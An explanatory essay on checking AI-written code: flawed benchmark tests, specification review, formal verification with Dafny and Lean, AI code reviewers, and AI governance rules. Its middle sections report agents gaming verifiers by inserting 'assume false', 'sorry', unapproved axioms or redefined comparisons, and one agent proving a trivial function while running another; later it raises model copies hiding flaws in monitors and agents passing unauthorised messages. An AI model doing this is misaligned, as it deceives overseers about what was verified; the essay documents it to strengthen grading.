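When researchers score code by running tests, the tests are in effect the specification. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist uses the term "outcome validity" for the question of whether such tests measure what they were meant to measure.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of a benchmark that AI companies had widely used to compare their models. Each of its 500 problems asks a model to fix a real issue in a public software project, and hidden tests decide whether the fix is right. OpenAI audited 138 of the problems and found that at least 59.4 percent had serious flaws that made them very hard or impossible to solve fairly:

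- In 35.5 percent, the tests demanded details that a correct fix didn't need. In one case, they looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description. A fix that used another name failed.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. In one case, the original programmers had fixed three issues at once. The model saw a description of only one, but the tests covered all three.
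- The other 5.1 percent had various other problems.

OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct fixes make a problem harder to pass, so this group would tend to contain a larger share of flawed problems than a random sample. About 82 of the 138 were flawed, which is 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 problems. The true share in the whole benchmark is at least that high, but it may be far below 59 percent. The Decoder nevertheless reported that 59.4 percent of all the benchmark's tasks were flawed. It also pointed out that OpenAI might have a strategic interest in discrediting a benchmark that makes its rivals look good.

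The way OpenAI chose the problems also hid the opposite fault, tests that are too weak. A bad fix can pass weak tests, so o3 would probably have passed these problems consistently and the audit would have missed them. SWE-Proof found that about a quarter of passing fixes failed on some other input, which suggests that weak tests are common too.

These faults remained even though three experts had independently checked each problem to remove unfair tests before OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024. For the new audit, at least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team confirmed the faults they found.

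Tests that are too strong can also reward a model for having seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Later in 2026, it also audited that benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark). Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this review judged 249 broken (34.1 percent).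 OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

The engineers and the agents differed most over tests that were too weak. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1 percent. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher.

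The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 27 to 34 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3 percent must be passing broken tasks that make up at least 8 to 14 percent of the benchmark. The score alone doesn't show whether it passed them because the tests are weak, because it guessed an unstated requirement, or because it remembered the answer.

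These errors can affect safety decisions because OpenAI uses such benchmarks to track dangerous capabilities. Tests that are too weak make a model look more capable than it is, which may lead to unnecessary precautions. If the tests are too strong, the model looks less capable than it is, and a company could release it with too few precautions.

### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer who only reads a specification and approves it will miss errors, as the experts did with GPT-4's "strong" specification. Before trusting one, the reviewer should ask the team for the following:

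1. **A description in ordinary language that the person who needs the program has approved.** Each sentence should point to a clause, and each clause to a sentence. A sentence without a clause suggests that the specification is too weak, and a clause without a sentence suggests that it is too strong.
2. **A wrong output that only one clause rejects, for each clause.** For the filter, these could be [a, b, a, c] for the first clause, [a, c] for the second and [a, c, a] for the third. If the team can't find one, the clause may be redundant.
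3. **Right outputs for several different inputs, and a program that meets the specification.** These help to catch clauses that are too strong or that contradict each other.
4. **Inputs that the precondition refuses, and some unusual ones that it accepts.** All ten errors in AuXSpec's accepted specifications concerned which inputs were valid.
5. **The source of the expected answers.** At least some should come from a person who didn't write the specification or the code.
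6. **A list of borderline cases, with the decision on each and the name of the person who made it.** The paraphrase belongs here.

For a small function like the filter, this might take an hour or two. A team with hundreds of specifications would have to focus on those whose failure could change a result or cause harm.

A reviewer who suspects an error should write down an input and output that expose it, as the AuXSpec reviewer had to do for every error. "This accepts an empty list" is easier to check than "this clause seems too loose," which can start a long argument. The team should keep these examples and rerun them after every change, because a correction can introduce a new mistake. In two AuXSpec problems, an AI judge correctly rejected a draft, but the repair introduced the error that the human reviewer later found.

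## Checking code against its specification

Once a reviewer has accepted the filter's three clauses, the team still has to show that its code obeys them, ideally with a proof.

### How a verifier works

A verifier such as Dafny turns each path through a program into a logical statement and tries to prove it. Suppose a program consists of the line `y := x + 1`, with the precondition that *x* is at least 0 and the postcondition that *y* is greater than 0. The verifier has to prove that, for all whole numbers *x* and *y*, if *x* ≥ 0 and *y* = *x* + 1, then *y* > 0.

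It passes this statement to a solver, which looks for values that make it false. If the solver proves there are none, the line is correct for every permitted *x*. If the line were `y := x - 1`, the solver could return *x* = 0 as a counterexample. The solver may also stop without an answer, even if the code is correct. The programmer then has to help, usually by adding intermediate facts for the solver to prove first.

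An "if" statement creates two paths, so the verifier needs a proof for each. When one function calls another, the verifier proves that the call meets the called function's precondition and then assumes its postcondition, so it can check the functions one at a time.

Loops are harder to verify because the number of passes isn't known in advance. The programmer therefore supplies a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the loop starts and still holds after every pass. The verifier proves both parts and can then assume the invariant holds when the loop ends.

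### Proving the filter's loop

The filter goes through the training list and copies each item that isn't an evaluation question:

```
kept := [];
for i := 0 to |items|
  invariant kept == Filtered(items[..i], questions)
{
  if items[i] !in questions {
    kept := kept + [items[i]];
  }
}
```

Here |items| is the length of the list and items[..i] is its first *i* items. The team defines Filtered separately. For an empty list, Filtered returns an empty list. For a longer list, it filters everything before the last item, then adds the last item if it isn't an evaluation question.

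The invariant says that the result so far equals the filtered version of the items read so far. The proof has three parts:

1. **Start.** The program has read nothing and kept nothing, and the filtered version of an empty list is empty.
2. **Step.** Suppose the invariant holds after *i* items. If the next item is a question, the code adds nothing, and neither does the definition of Filtered. If it isn't, both add it at the end. Either way, the invariant holds after *i* + 1 items.
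3. **End.** The program has now read the whole list, so the result is the filtered version of the whole list.

For the list a, q, b, a, the result grows from [] to [a], stays at [a] when the program reads q, then becomes [a, b] and finally [a, b, a].

The team must also show that Filtered satisfies the three clauses, again by adding one item at a time. Adding a question leaves the result unchanged, so it still contains no questions. Adding any other item puts one copy at the end of both lists, so the counts still match and the order stays the same.

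Different mistakes break different parts of the proof. If the loop began at the second item, the start would fail, because the program would have skipped the first item. If the code dropped duplicates, the step would fail. If the loop stopped one item early, the invariant would hold throughout but wouldn't cover the last item, so the end would fail.

Dafny may reject this proof at first even though it is correct. Wang and colleagues describe a similar loop that Dafny could not verify without an explicit statement that removing the last of the first *i* + 1 items leaves the first *i* items. Filling such gaps takes programmers a lot of time, and AI models are fairly good at it. Wang and colleagues also built a system that temporarily splits a program into smaller functions, has a model prove each one, and then transfers the proof to the original code. It verified 86 percent of their harder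 tasks, compared with 68 percent for their baseline.

### The vericoding benchmark

In vericoding, an AI model receives a formal specification and writes both the code and the proof. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gathered tasks from existing verification benchmarks, ordinary programming problems and the documentation of mathematical software. They replaced any code and proofs with gaps for the model to fill. Models wrote formal specifications for tasks that had none, and translated specifications between Dafny, Verus and Lean. This produced 12,504 specifications, of which 10,868 passed checks on compiling, formatting and quality.

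Nine models tried the tasks, usually with five attempts each and the verifier's error messages after every failure.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

For a team with one model, the middle column is more relevant than the right-hand column, which people usually quote. The Lean row leaves out 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, on which GPT-5 scored 38 percent.

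The differences don't show that Dafny is the best language for every job, since its whole numbers have no upper limit, whereas proofs in Verus must also rule out results too large for the computer's number format. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models did worse in Lean because most of their Lean training was on mathematics. In a sample of solved tasks that they inspected, about 9 percent had specifications that were too weak and another 15 percent had poor translations, so nearly a quarter of the sampled successes were on tasks that differed from the intended ones.

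### Progress in 2026

The 2025 rates are now out of date, at least for small functions. Qian and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 correct specifications for 400 tasks and let it repair its code using the verifier's messages. It produced verified code for 91 of 100 tasks in C and for all 300 in Java, Rust and Python. Its success rate was only 65.5 percent when it also had to write the specifications. The 2025 rates came from different tasks, so comparing them with these results doesn't measure progress exactly.

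Whole projects are harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) translated parts of 43 real software projects into Lean and wrote 2,705 specifications for them. Agents had 90 minutes per project to write the code and prove that it met every specification. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, proved 87.3 percent of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight, partly because it was still writing proofs when time ran out. The GPT-5.5 runs cost about $67 per project, so the price would rarely be an obstacle.

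One project was a blockchain program that works like a piggy bank. Every agent proved the same 17 specifications, which concerned single actions, such as rejecting a negative deposit. They all failed to prove the same six, which concerned every state the system could reach, for instance that the recorded balance always matches the money in the account. To prove that, an agent has to find an invariant that holds after any sequence of actions, much as the filter's invariant holds after any number of passes.

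Results are also much lower on some benchmarks that score the whole process. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) report that their system succeeded in 7.8 percent of attempts on one set of Rust problems. The best earlier result, from GPT-5.5, was 5.5 percent, although the two systems had different budgets. Companies have released stronger models since some of these tests, so a laboratory should try a current model on its own code before deciding what is feasible.

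### What a proof leaves out

A verifier can accept a program without proving anything about its answers. Vempaty and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 follow an earlier method for writing Python programs by way of Dafny. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs for one benchmark, but 94.7 percent of those had no postcondition. The method's example prompt used test cases instead, which Dafny assumes will pass during verification and checks only when the program runs. Dafny had still shown that the programs would finish and would avoid errors such as reading past the end of a list.

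Only 1.9 percent of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification. This measure is slightly too strict, because a postcondition can be good without such a reference. Even in Vempaty and colleagues' own system, which requires the reference, 11 to 15 percent of verified programs failed hidden tests on two benchmarks. Wrong or incomplete specifications probably caused most of these failures.

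When the postcondition is right, the proof still depends on several things outside the program:

- **The compiler.** The verifier checks the code that the programmer wrote, but the computer runs the compiler's translation. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, reported more than 325 unknown bugs to compiler developers over three years. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.
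- **The verifier.** A bug in Dafny or its solver could make it accept a false proof. Lean reduces this risk by having a small core program, the kernel, check every step.
- **The hardware.** A faulty memory chip can change an item after the filter has correctly copied it.
- **The input.** The proof covers only inputs that meet the precondition, and an unverified script may supply others.

These gaps cause real failures. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems. None were in the verified protocols, and most were where verified code met unverified code, such as code that reads files or network messages. A team that verifies its filter should therefore test the script that loads the data especially carefully.

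A proof also doesn't cover qualities that the specification omits, such as speed. In five of the *Vero* runs, the agent replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to verify but less efficient. The lost efficiency may not matter for a small dataset, but it may be a problem for a filter that has to read billions of items.

### Proofs with hidden assumptions

Any statement follows from a false one, so a model that adds `assume false` to a Dafny program can prove anything. In Lean, it can write `sorry` in place of a proof or declare the desired conclusion as an axiom. An impossible precondition also works. If the filter required a list with fewer than zero items, every version of it would pass, because no input could meet that requirement.

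Ye and colleagues' grader first takes a clean version of the project and copies in only the parts that the agent was allowed to write, which undoes any change to the specifications. It then has Lean list the axioms behind each proof and accepts only the three standard ones, plus any that the benchmark's designers have approved.

This second check rejected 368 results. The most common reason was use of the command `native_decide`, which proves a claim by running compiled code, so the proof depends on the compiler as well as the kernel. One agent used it to prove a true claim about all 58 characters of an encoding, but the proof relied on more software than the rules allowed.

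The grader's last check is for definitions that change what a specification means. For example, an agent could redefine "less than or equal to" for decimal numbers so that it is always true, which would make every specification that uses the comparison easy to prove.

The cleverest case involved a program that finds the cheapest route through a network. The agent defined the function as "whatever answer the specification requires", which made the proof trivial, and then told Lean to run an ordinary algorithm in its place. That algorithm matched the reference program on all 20,440 test networks and may well have been correct, but the proof did not cover it. The grader now rejects any submission that uses this method to run a different function from the one it proves correct.

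A reviewer can do much of this without a special grader by searching for assumptions and printing the list of axioms. For Dafny code, reusing the deliberately altered programs from the specification check also helps. If Dafny accepts one that the specification should reject, something in the file has probably disabled the verifier.

### When proof is out of reach

Most research code will never be proved correct, because it depends on large Python libraries that nobody has specified. The team can still use their code's specification for property testing, in which a script generates random inputs and checks that each output satisfies the clauses.

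Suppose the filter deletes questions from the list while looping through it, and so skips the item after each deletion. When two questions are next to each other, the second stays in the list. If the script builds random ten-item lists from a, b and q, 58 percent of them will contain two neighbouring q's, so ten lists will almost certainly expose the bug.

The test's usefulness depends heavily on the choice of inputs. If the script instead picked items from a million possible strings, only one of which was a question, 1,000 lists of ten would have about a 1 percent chance of containing that question, so a filter that did nothing could pass. Property testing also tends to miss bugs with a rare trigger, such as one that appears only in lists longer than a million items. The test also won't check for paraphrases if the specification doesn't cover them.

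Researchers can also have two people or models write the filter separately, then compare the outputs. Because the specification allows only one output for each input, any difference means at least one program is wrong. Yang and colleagues found many of their compiler bugs this way, by running the same random programs through several compilers.

Comparing two programs written from the same specification misses errors that both share. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, ran a million tests on 27 programs that different people had written from the same specification. Programs failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programs written by two AI models may also share errors if the models learned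 from much of the same code.

A human reviewer can notice problems that nobody thought to specify, such as a filter that overwrites the only copy of the training data. Reviewers are less reliable at spotting a skipped item in a long function, which a random test would catch in seconds. Chip designers often combine methods, proving the smaller parts of a design correct and running random tests on the whole. A laboratory could prove its access rule correct, run property tests on its filters and scorers, and have reviewers focus on the code that connects them.

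### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes verifying what an AI system does in the world, as well as the software around it, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, according to the world model, the system stays within the specification, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

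For an AI that designs medicines, the specification might limit how toxic a proposed molecule can be, and the world model would have to predict what the molecule does in the body.

The paper's main argument is that testing can't justify enough confidence in a powerful system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Somebody could also plant a hidden behaviour that is practically impossible to find without knowing the trigger. The paper compares AI to bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade in the 1870s. Better theory has since cut the rate to below 0.4 percent per decade. Max Tegmark, a co-author, argues in his talk *Provably Safe AI* that the law should ban artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, much as it bans the sale of drugs without them.

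The usual objection is that nobody can model the world well enough. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes a critique by Andrew Dickson, who gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had guarantees about its software, but none that it would land safely or that a short circuit wouldn't disable its computer. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that some of the biological proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He welcomes using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

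Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over 100 steps holds with at least 90 percent probability. Over 1,000 steps, this minimum falls to 37 percent, so the reply works best for short tasks.

They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because a model inside a neural network may be accurate even if people can't inspect it or use it in a proof. Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and theirs at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage, provided that people don't trust the proof more than its assumptions justify.

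*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by one of the paper's co-authors, adds that a model can be useful without being exact. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If the true temperature always stays below 50, any safety proof based on that limit holds. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a cautious backup system when they diverge. The verifier then has to prove only that the backup could still take over safely, which is easier than proving that the main system will never go wrong.

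One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* likes the monitoring but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That seems too harsh, since the guarantee depends on the world model and the monitor checks whether that model still fits reality. Another commenter asks how anyone would build such a model of human psychology, a harder question to answer. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of possible human behaviour and proving that the system is safe for all of it. But a range wide enough to be reliable would include people who misread or misuse good advice, and few useful chatbots could be proved safe for all of them.

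The proposal is therefore most promising where the surroundings are simple and people control them, as in parts of aviation and rail. A closed test environment may also qualify if every outgoing request must pass through one gateway. Even there, the proofs have to cover long sequences of actions, and none of the agents in *Vero* produced such a proof for the piggy bank.

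## Applying these processes across a large laboratory or a whole field

A careful reviewer might need an hour or two to check one small data filter. A mid-sized software company can produce about 7,000 code changes a month, and AI models now write most of the code at some organizations. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. That figure is self-reported, and lines of code are a poor measure of work, but someone still has to decide whether to trust the code.

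### More code than people can review

The best evidence on how well review holds up comes from an ordinary business software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer had told staff to use AI to double the number of code changes each engineer merged per month. They met the target in the tenth month, when output per person reached 2.09 times its earlier level. AI accounted for only part of that rise. The main estimate, which compares each developer before and after adopting the tools and removes company-wide trends, is that AI increased output by a factor of 1.46.

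The total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to review, and the company turned to automated review:

| Share of code changes that received | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
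| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If these shares have the same starting point as the growth in volume, reviewers commented on about 1.7 times as many changes as before (3.1 × 21/39), but the number of changes without comments quadrupled (3.1 × 79/61). The typical change was also nearly twice as long.

The code doesn't seem to have suddenly got worse. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects. The measures would be especially weak for research code, because people only undo a change when they notice something wrong. If a change makes a scoring program silently drop crashed transcripts, the program still produces a believable number, so nobody has a reason to undo the change.

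AI developers' public projects show a similar pattern, though less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations. Somebody other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the changes with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors account for much of the gap. Among "fleet operators", who rely most heavily on automation, the review rate fell below 30 percent. This group was already getting less review than most in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, when its rate was about 50 percent.

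He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, deciding beforehand which changes can be merged without human review, and keeping track of the code that nobody reads. A laboratory could decide which changes need human review by file, requiring a person to read every change to the access rule, the stop control and the scorers behind published results, while letting an AI reviewer approve a change to a chart's colour. The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it needs human review, since a single line can open network access. If reviewers fall behind on the files that a person must read, changes to those files should wait, even if that slows the researchers down.

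### The labour of specifying and proving

Formal methods used to take far too much work for most research code. Yan and colleagues cite a study in which two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to write formal specifications for 50 entry-level programs, or 4.4 hours per program. They also cite about 20 person-years for proving seL4 correct, though it has fewer than 10,000 lines of C. seL4 is an operating system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and processes.

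AI models have greatly reduced the work of writing specifications. Yan and colleagues built a dataset with about 16,300 Dafny programs translated from Python. People designed the templates and instructions and spot-checked the finished proofs, but they wrote none of the specifications. Writing them by hand, at 4.4 hours each, would have taken about 72,000 hours, or 36 years for one person working full time. This comparison overstates the models' advantage, because a specification based on existing code can preserve the code's bugs.

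Proofs have become cheaper too. The best agent in the *Vero* tests proved most of its specifications for about $67 per project, but no agent could prove the piggy bank properties that had to hold in every reachable state. A kernel proof involves many such properties, so these results don't mean that an agent could repeat the seL4 proof for a few hundred dollars.

Most of the remaining work is checking that the specifications are right. If a laboratory has 500 small functions that matter, specifying them by hand at 4.4 hours each would take 2,200 hours. If models write the specifications and a person spends an hour and a half checking each, the work takes 750 hours, which is about a third as much but still 19 weeks of one person's time. Correcting faulty drafts would add to that. A laboratory could save more time by checking fewer functions than by checking each one faster, because a quick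 check can miss errors that only careful human review catches, like most of those in the AuXSpec sample.

### AI models as reviewers

A model can review every code change and every checklist at any hour. It can run checks that people do badly when they are bored, such as comparing the network setting on a form with the probe's result or finding contradictions within a paper's checklist.

Most developers still use AI as an assistant when they review code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent used it to understand a change or guide their review. Between 39 and 46 percent used it to draft comments that a person then checked, and 13 to 23 percent let it comment by itself. When AI comments appeared on changes they were reviewing, 89 percent checked whether the comments were valid, which takes time. The study found no evidence that AI review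 removes the problem of having too much code to review, but it can't rule out that AI review helps, because overloaded teams may be the most likely to adopt it.

More seriously, the model that checks the code may make the same mistake as the model that wrote it. Both might overlook the paraphrased evaluation questions or be wrong in the same way about how a software library works. The coding model's explanation can also mislead the checking model, as rewritten justifications did in Goldberg and colleagues' checklist experiment.

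Copies of a model might share an aim, which would be worse than sharing a mistake. If one copy were trying to hide a flaw in a monitoring program, another might recognise the flaw and not report it. This is more speculative, but OpenAI's agents did pass each other unauthorised messages in July.

There is little direct evidence on how often an AI author and an AI checker share errors. The closest figure here comes from Verus-SpecBench, where GPT-5.3-Codex approved 26 percent of the faulty specifications it had written. If a team had the model review each faulty specification twice, and the two reviews missed errors independently, about 7 percent would get through (0.26²). If both reviews failed because of the same misunderstanding, 26 percent would still get through, and the second review would only make the team more confident in them.

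Using another company's model as the checker should help, though perhaps not by much if both models were trained on similar data. The checker should see the original request before the author's explanation, and it should have to produce an input that breaks the code instead of giving an opinion. The team can measure the checker's detection rate by planting faults in the code. If it finds 40 of 50, its estimated detection rate is 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 66 to 90 percent. Some of the planted faults should be misunderstandings of the request, since a checker that finds every skipped list item may still miss inaccurate paraphrases.

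### Making rules harder to game

When publishing a paper or starting a run depends on a checklist, people have a reason to satisfy it with as little effort as possible. Navaie proposes seven measures to make empty compliance riskier. The last column gives one way someone might still get around each measure.

| Measure | What happens | Remaining loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Spot audits | Conferences and funders check a random sample of finished work and publish the overall results | Hoping not to be picked |
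| Verification lottery | Outsiders try to reproduce or break a fixed share of important safety claims, chosen at random | Presenting a safety claim as ordinary research |
| Signed releases | Authors publish fingerprints of their main files, so later changes show | Faking the data before release |
| Public corrections | Anyone can report an error and see the authors' reply | Work that nobody examines |
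| Logged exceptions | A public log says what the authors are withholding, why, who can see it and when they will reconsider | Giving a vague reason |
| Minimum fields for red-team reports | Every report states the threat, the limits on the attackers, what counted as success and a public summary | Hiring weak attackers |
| Disclosure of special access | Authors declare any models, computing power or tools that outsiders lack | None if authors are honest, but outsiders still can't repeat the work |

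Spot audits work only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose proper documentation takes 40 hours and a conference audits one paper in 20. Researchers who cared only about saving time would write the documentation only if getting caught set them back more than 800 hours (40 ÷ 0.05). A correction notice probably wouldn't, but withdrawing a paper that took a year to write would.

As written, the lottery includes only claims in the top two tiers, so a laboratory could avoid verification by putting its strongest claims in a lower tier, for example by describing a new safeguard as a "promising research result." Navaie argues that the lottery prevents this, but it would do so only if reviewers assigned the tiers themselves or included a few lower-tier claims in the draw.

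Nobody seems to have tested the seven measures together. Navaie accepts that a wealthy organisation could still produce convincing but hollow documents, and claims only that the measures would make cheating more visible and more costly. That seems fair for the audits and the lottery, in which somebody examines the work. The other five mostly create better records, which help little unless somebody reads them.

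### The cost of going first

A laboratory that adopts strict rules by itself takes on extra work while its competitors move faster. Navaie describes this as a coordination problem. Suppose there are two laboratories, and each loses 3 points if it adopts the rules. Each adoption also gives both laboratories 2 points, perhaps because accidents become rarer and the public trusts the field more. If both adopt, each ends up 1 point better off than if neither had. If only one adopts, it loses 1 point overall and the other gains 2.

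| | B adopts | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A does not** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A scores 1 point more by not adopting, and the same is true for B. If both therefore choose not to adopt, each gets 0, when each could have had 1 if both had adopted. A penalty of 2 points for not adopting would make adopting the better choice. If B adopts, A would then get 1 by adopting and 0 by not adopting. If B doesn't adopt, A would get −1 by adopting and −2 by not adopting.

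Navaie suggests three sources of such a penalty. Conferences and journals could reject important safety claims that lack an outside test and full materials for replication. Funders could set aside 5 to 10 percent of their safety research budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims, so no laboratory would have to pay for checking its competitors' claims. Regulators and large customers could ask for the same evidence before approving or buying a system. Navaie would start with conferences and funders because regulation is slow.

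This order makes sense for academic research but gives less leverage over the largest companies, because they can publish safety claims on their own websites and few of them need grants. Navaie concedes that none of the three removes the disadvantage for a laboratory that competes purely on capability.

The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could help more directly, because competitors that adopt a rule at the same time don't fall behind each other. They could still fall behind companies that don't join, and they would have an incentive to agree on rules that none of them finds difficult to follow.

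### Too many standards

A laboratory that wants to follow good practice still has to decide which recommendations to adopt. *Harmonizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), combines more than 7,000 recommended practices from 52 reports into a single framework. According to CSET's *Key Takeaways from “Harmonizing AI Guidance”*, the framework has 258 recommendations in 34 topics, and an organisation would otherwise need at least seven frameworks to cover roughly the same material.

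The 27-to-one reduction suggests that much of the original guidance overlapped, but 258 recommendations are still far too many to check at a pause point. They range from physical security and staff training to privacy, so a research team would have to pick out the few that affect its experiments. The framework also shows which practices were most prominent in the existing guidance. Those are a reasonable place to start, but a practice may be prominent because organisations copied it from each other, whether or not it works.

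Attempts to simplify the standards are also multiplying. In *The Unified Control Framework*, Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025) consolidate them differently, into 42 controls. All three work at Credo AI, which has a commercial interest in AI governance. CSET has since published *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, which gathers more than 1,200 resources for carrying out its own framework. A laboratory would probably do better to keep one short set of its own rules and note beside each which outside standards it satisfies. The people running experiments would then need to know only those rules.

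Merging documents also can't supply something that none of them contains. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, an Oxford-led review, found that most existing standards for managing AI risk were written for systems with a narrow purpose. They sort the gaps into three types:

- **Researchers don't agree on the science.** For example, methods that make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge often suppress it only until somebody attacks or retrains the model, and it isn't clear how to make the effect last.
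- **Established risk management doesn't fit.** In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. AI developers usually set thresholds for what a model can do, which don't say how likely or how severe the harm would be.
- **People know what to do but don't do it well.** Developers know they should list foreseeable misuses, for instance, but most organisations don't do so systematically.

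Better checklists and a merged framework can help with the third type. For the other two, a detailed rule may only hide the disagreement. It would be more honest for a laboratory to record its assumption, the reason for it and a date to review it.

Ziosi and colleagues also describe how the overall risk could grow even if every decision followed the rules. Many developers judge a new model by how much risk it adds compared with existing models. If a rule allowed each new model to be 10 percent riskier than the last, the risk could more than double over eight releases that all passed (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1). A fixed limit would prevent this, but developers would first have to agree on how to measure the risk.

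Ziosi and colleagues deliberately offer no solutions, but they name the people best placed to work on each problem. Their review is therefore more useful to a standards body deciding what to study than to a team that has to start a run soon.

### Voluntary rules, conditions and laws

The means of enforcement differ in whom they reach and what happens to people who ignore them.

| Type of rule | Whom it reaches | Consequence of ignoring it | Main weakness |
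|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standard | Anyone who chooses to follow it | Perhaps a worse reputation | The first to adopt bears the cost |
| Journal or conference condition | Researchers who want to publish there | Rejection | Companies can publish elsewhere |
| Funder's condition | People who need the grant | No money | The richest laboratories don't need it |
| Illinois's law | Developers of the most powerful models | Civil action by the state | Each company writes much of the standard it must meet |

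Journals and funders can change behaviour quickly by setting conditions on publication or funding that people need. Medical journals began enforcing their rule on trial registration in September 2005. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, reported that the number of registered trials rose by 73 percent over those months. Registering a trial is much easier than running it well, so a similar condition for AI safety might produce many preregistrations without making them precise.

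Illinois has gone further than any other US state in requiring such processes by law. On 6 July 2026, its governor signed an act that follows laws in California and New York but adds independent audits. According to *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, from 2028 the largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. They must also hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that the public will see redacted summaries, while the state's emergency management agency and attorney general will receive the full reports.

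Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from companies' own reports to independent verification. However, the auditor will largely check a company against its own framework. The act lists the subjects that a framework must cover but lets the company define its thresholds. An auditor could check a rule such as "no run starts until a probe has confirmed the network setting" in an afternoon, but would find it much harder to show that a laboratory had violated "we take appropriate steps to secure test environments". The audits could therefore push companies towards vaguer promises unless the state or the auditors insist on rules specific enough for a violation to be clear.

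The law also leaves out most everyday research. Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* explains that a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. A misleading analysis or a badly specified scorer would matter to an auditor only if it affected how the company managed such a risk, or if the company had made a promise about it in its framework.

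Even so, the law may already have had some influence. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed the bill and published its voluntary *Frontier Governance Framework* on the day the Illinois House passed the bill. OpenAI designed the framework to match the requirements of all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because the leading developers operate in those states. The federal government could still disrupt this standard, since the Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers.

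### Whether detailed rules favour large firms

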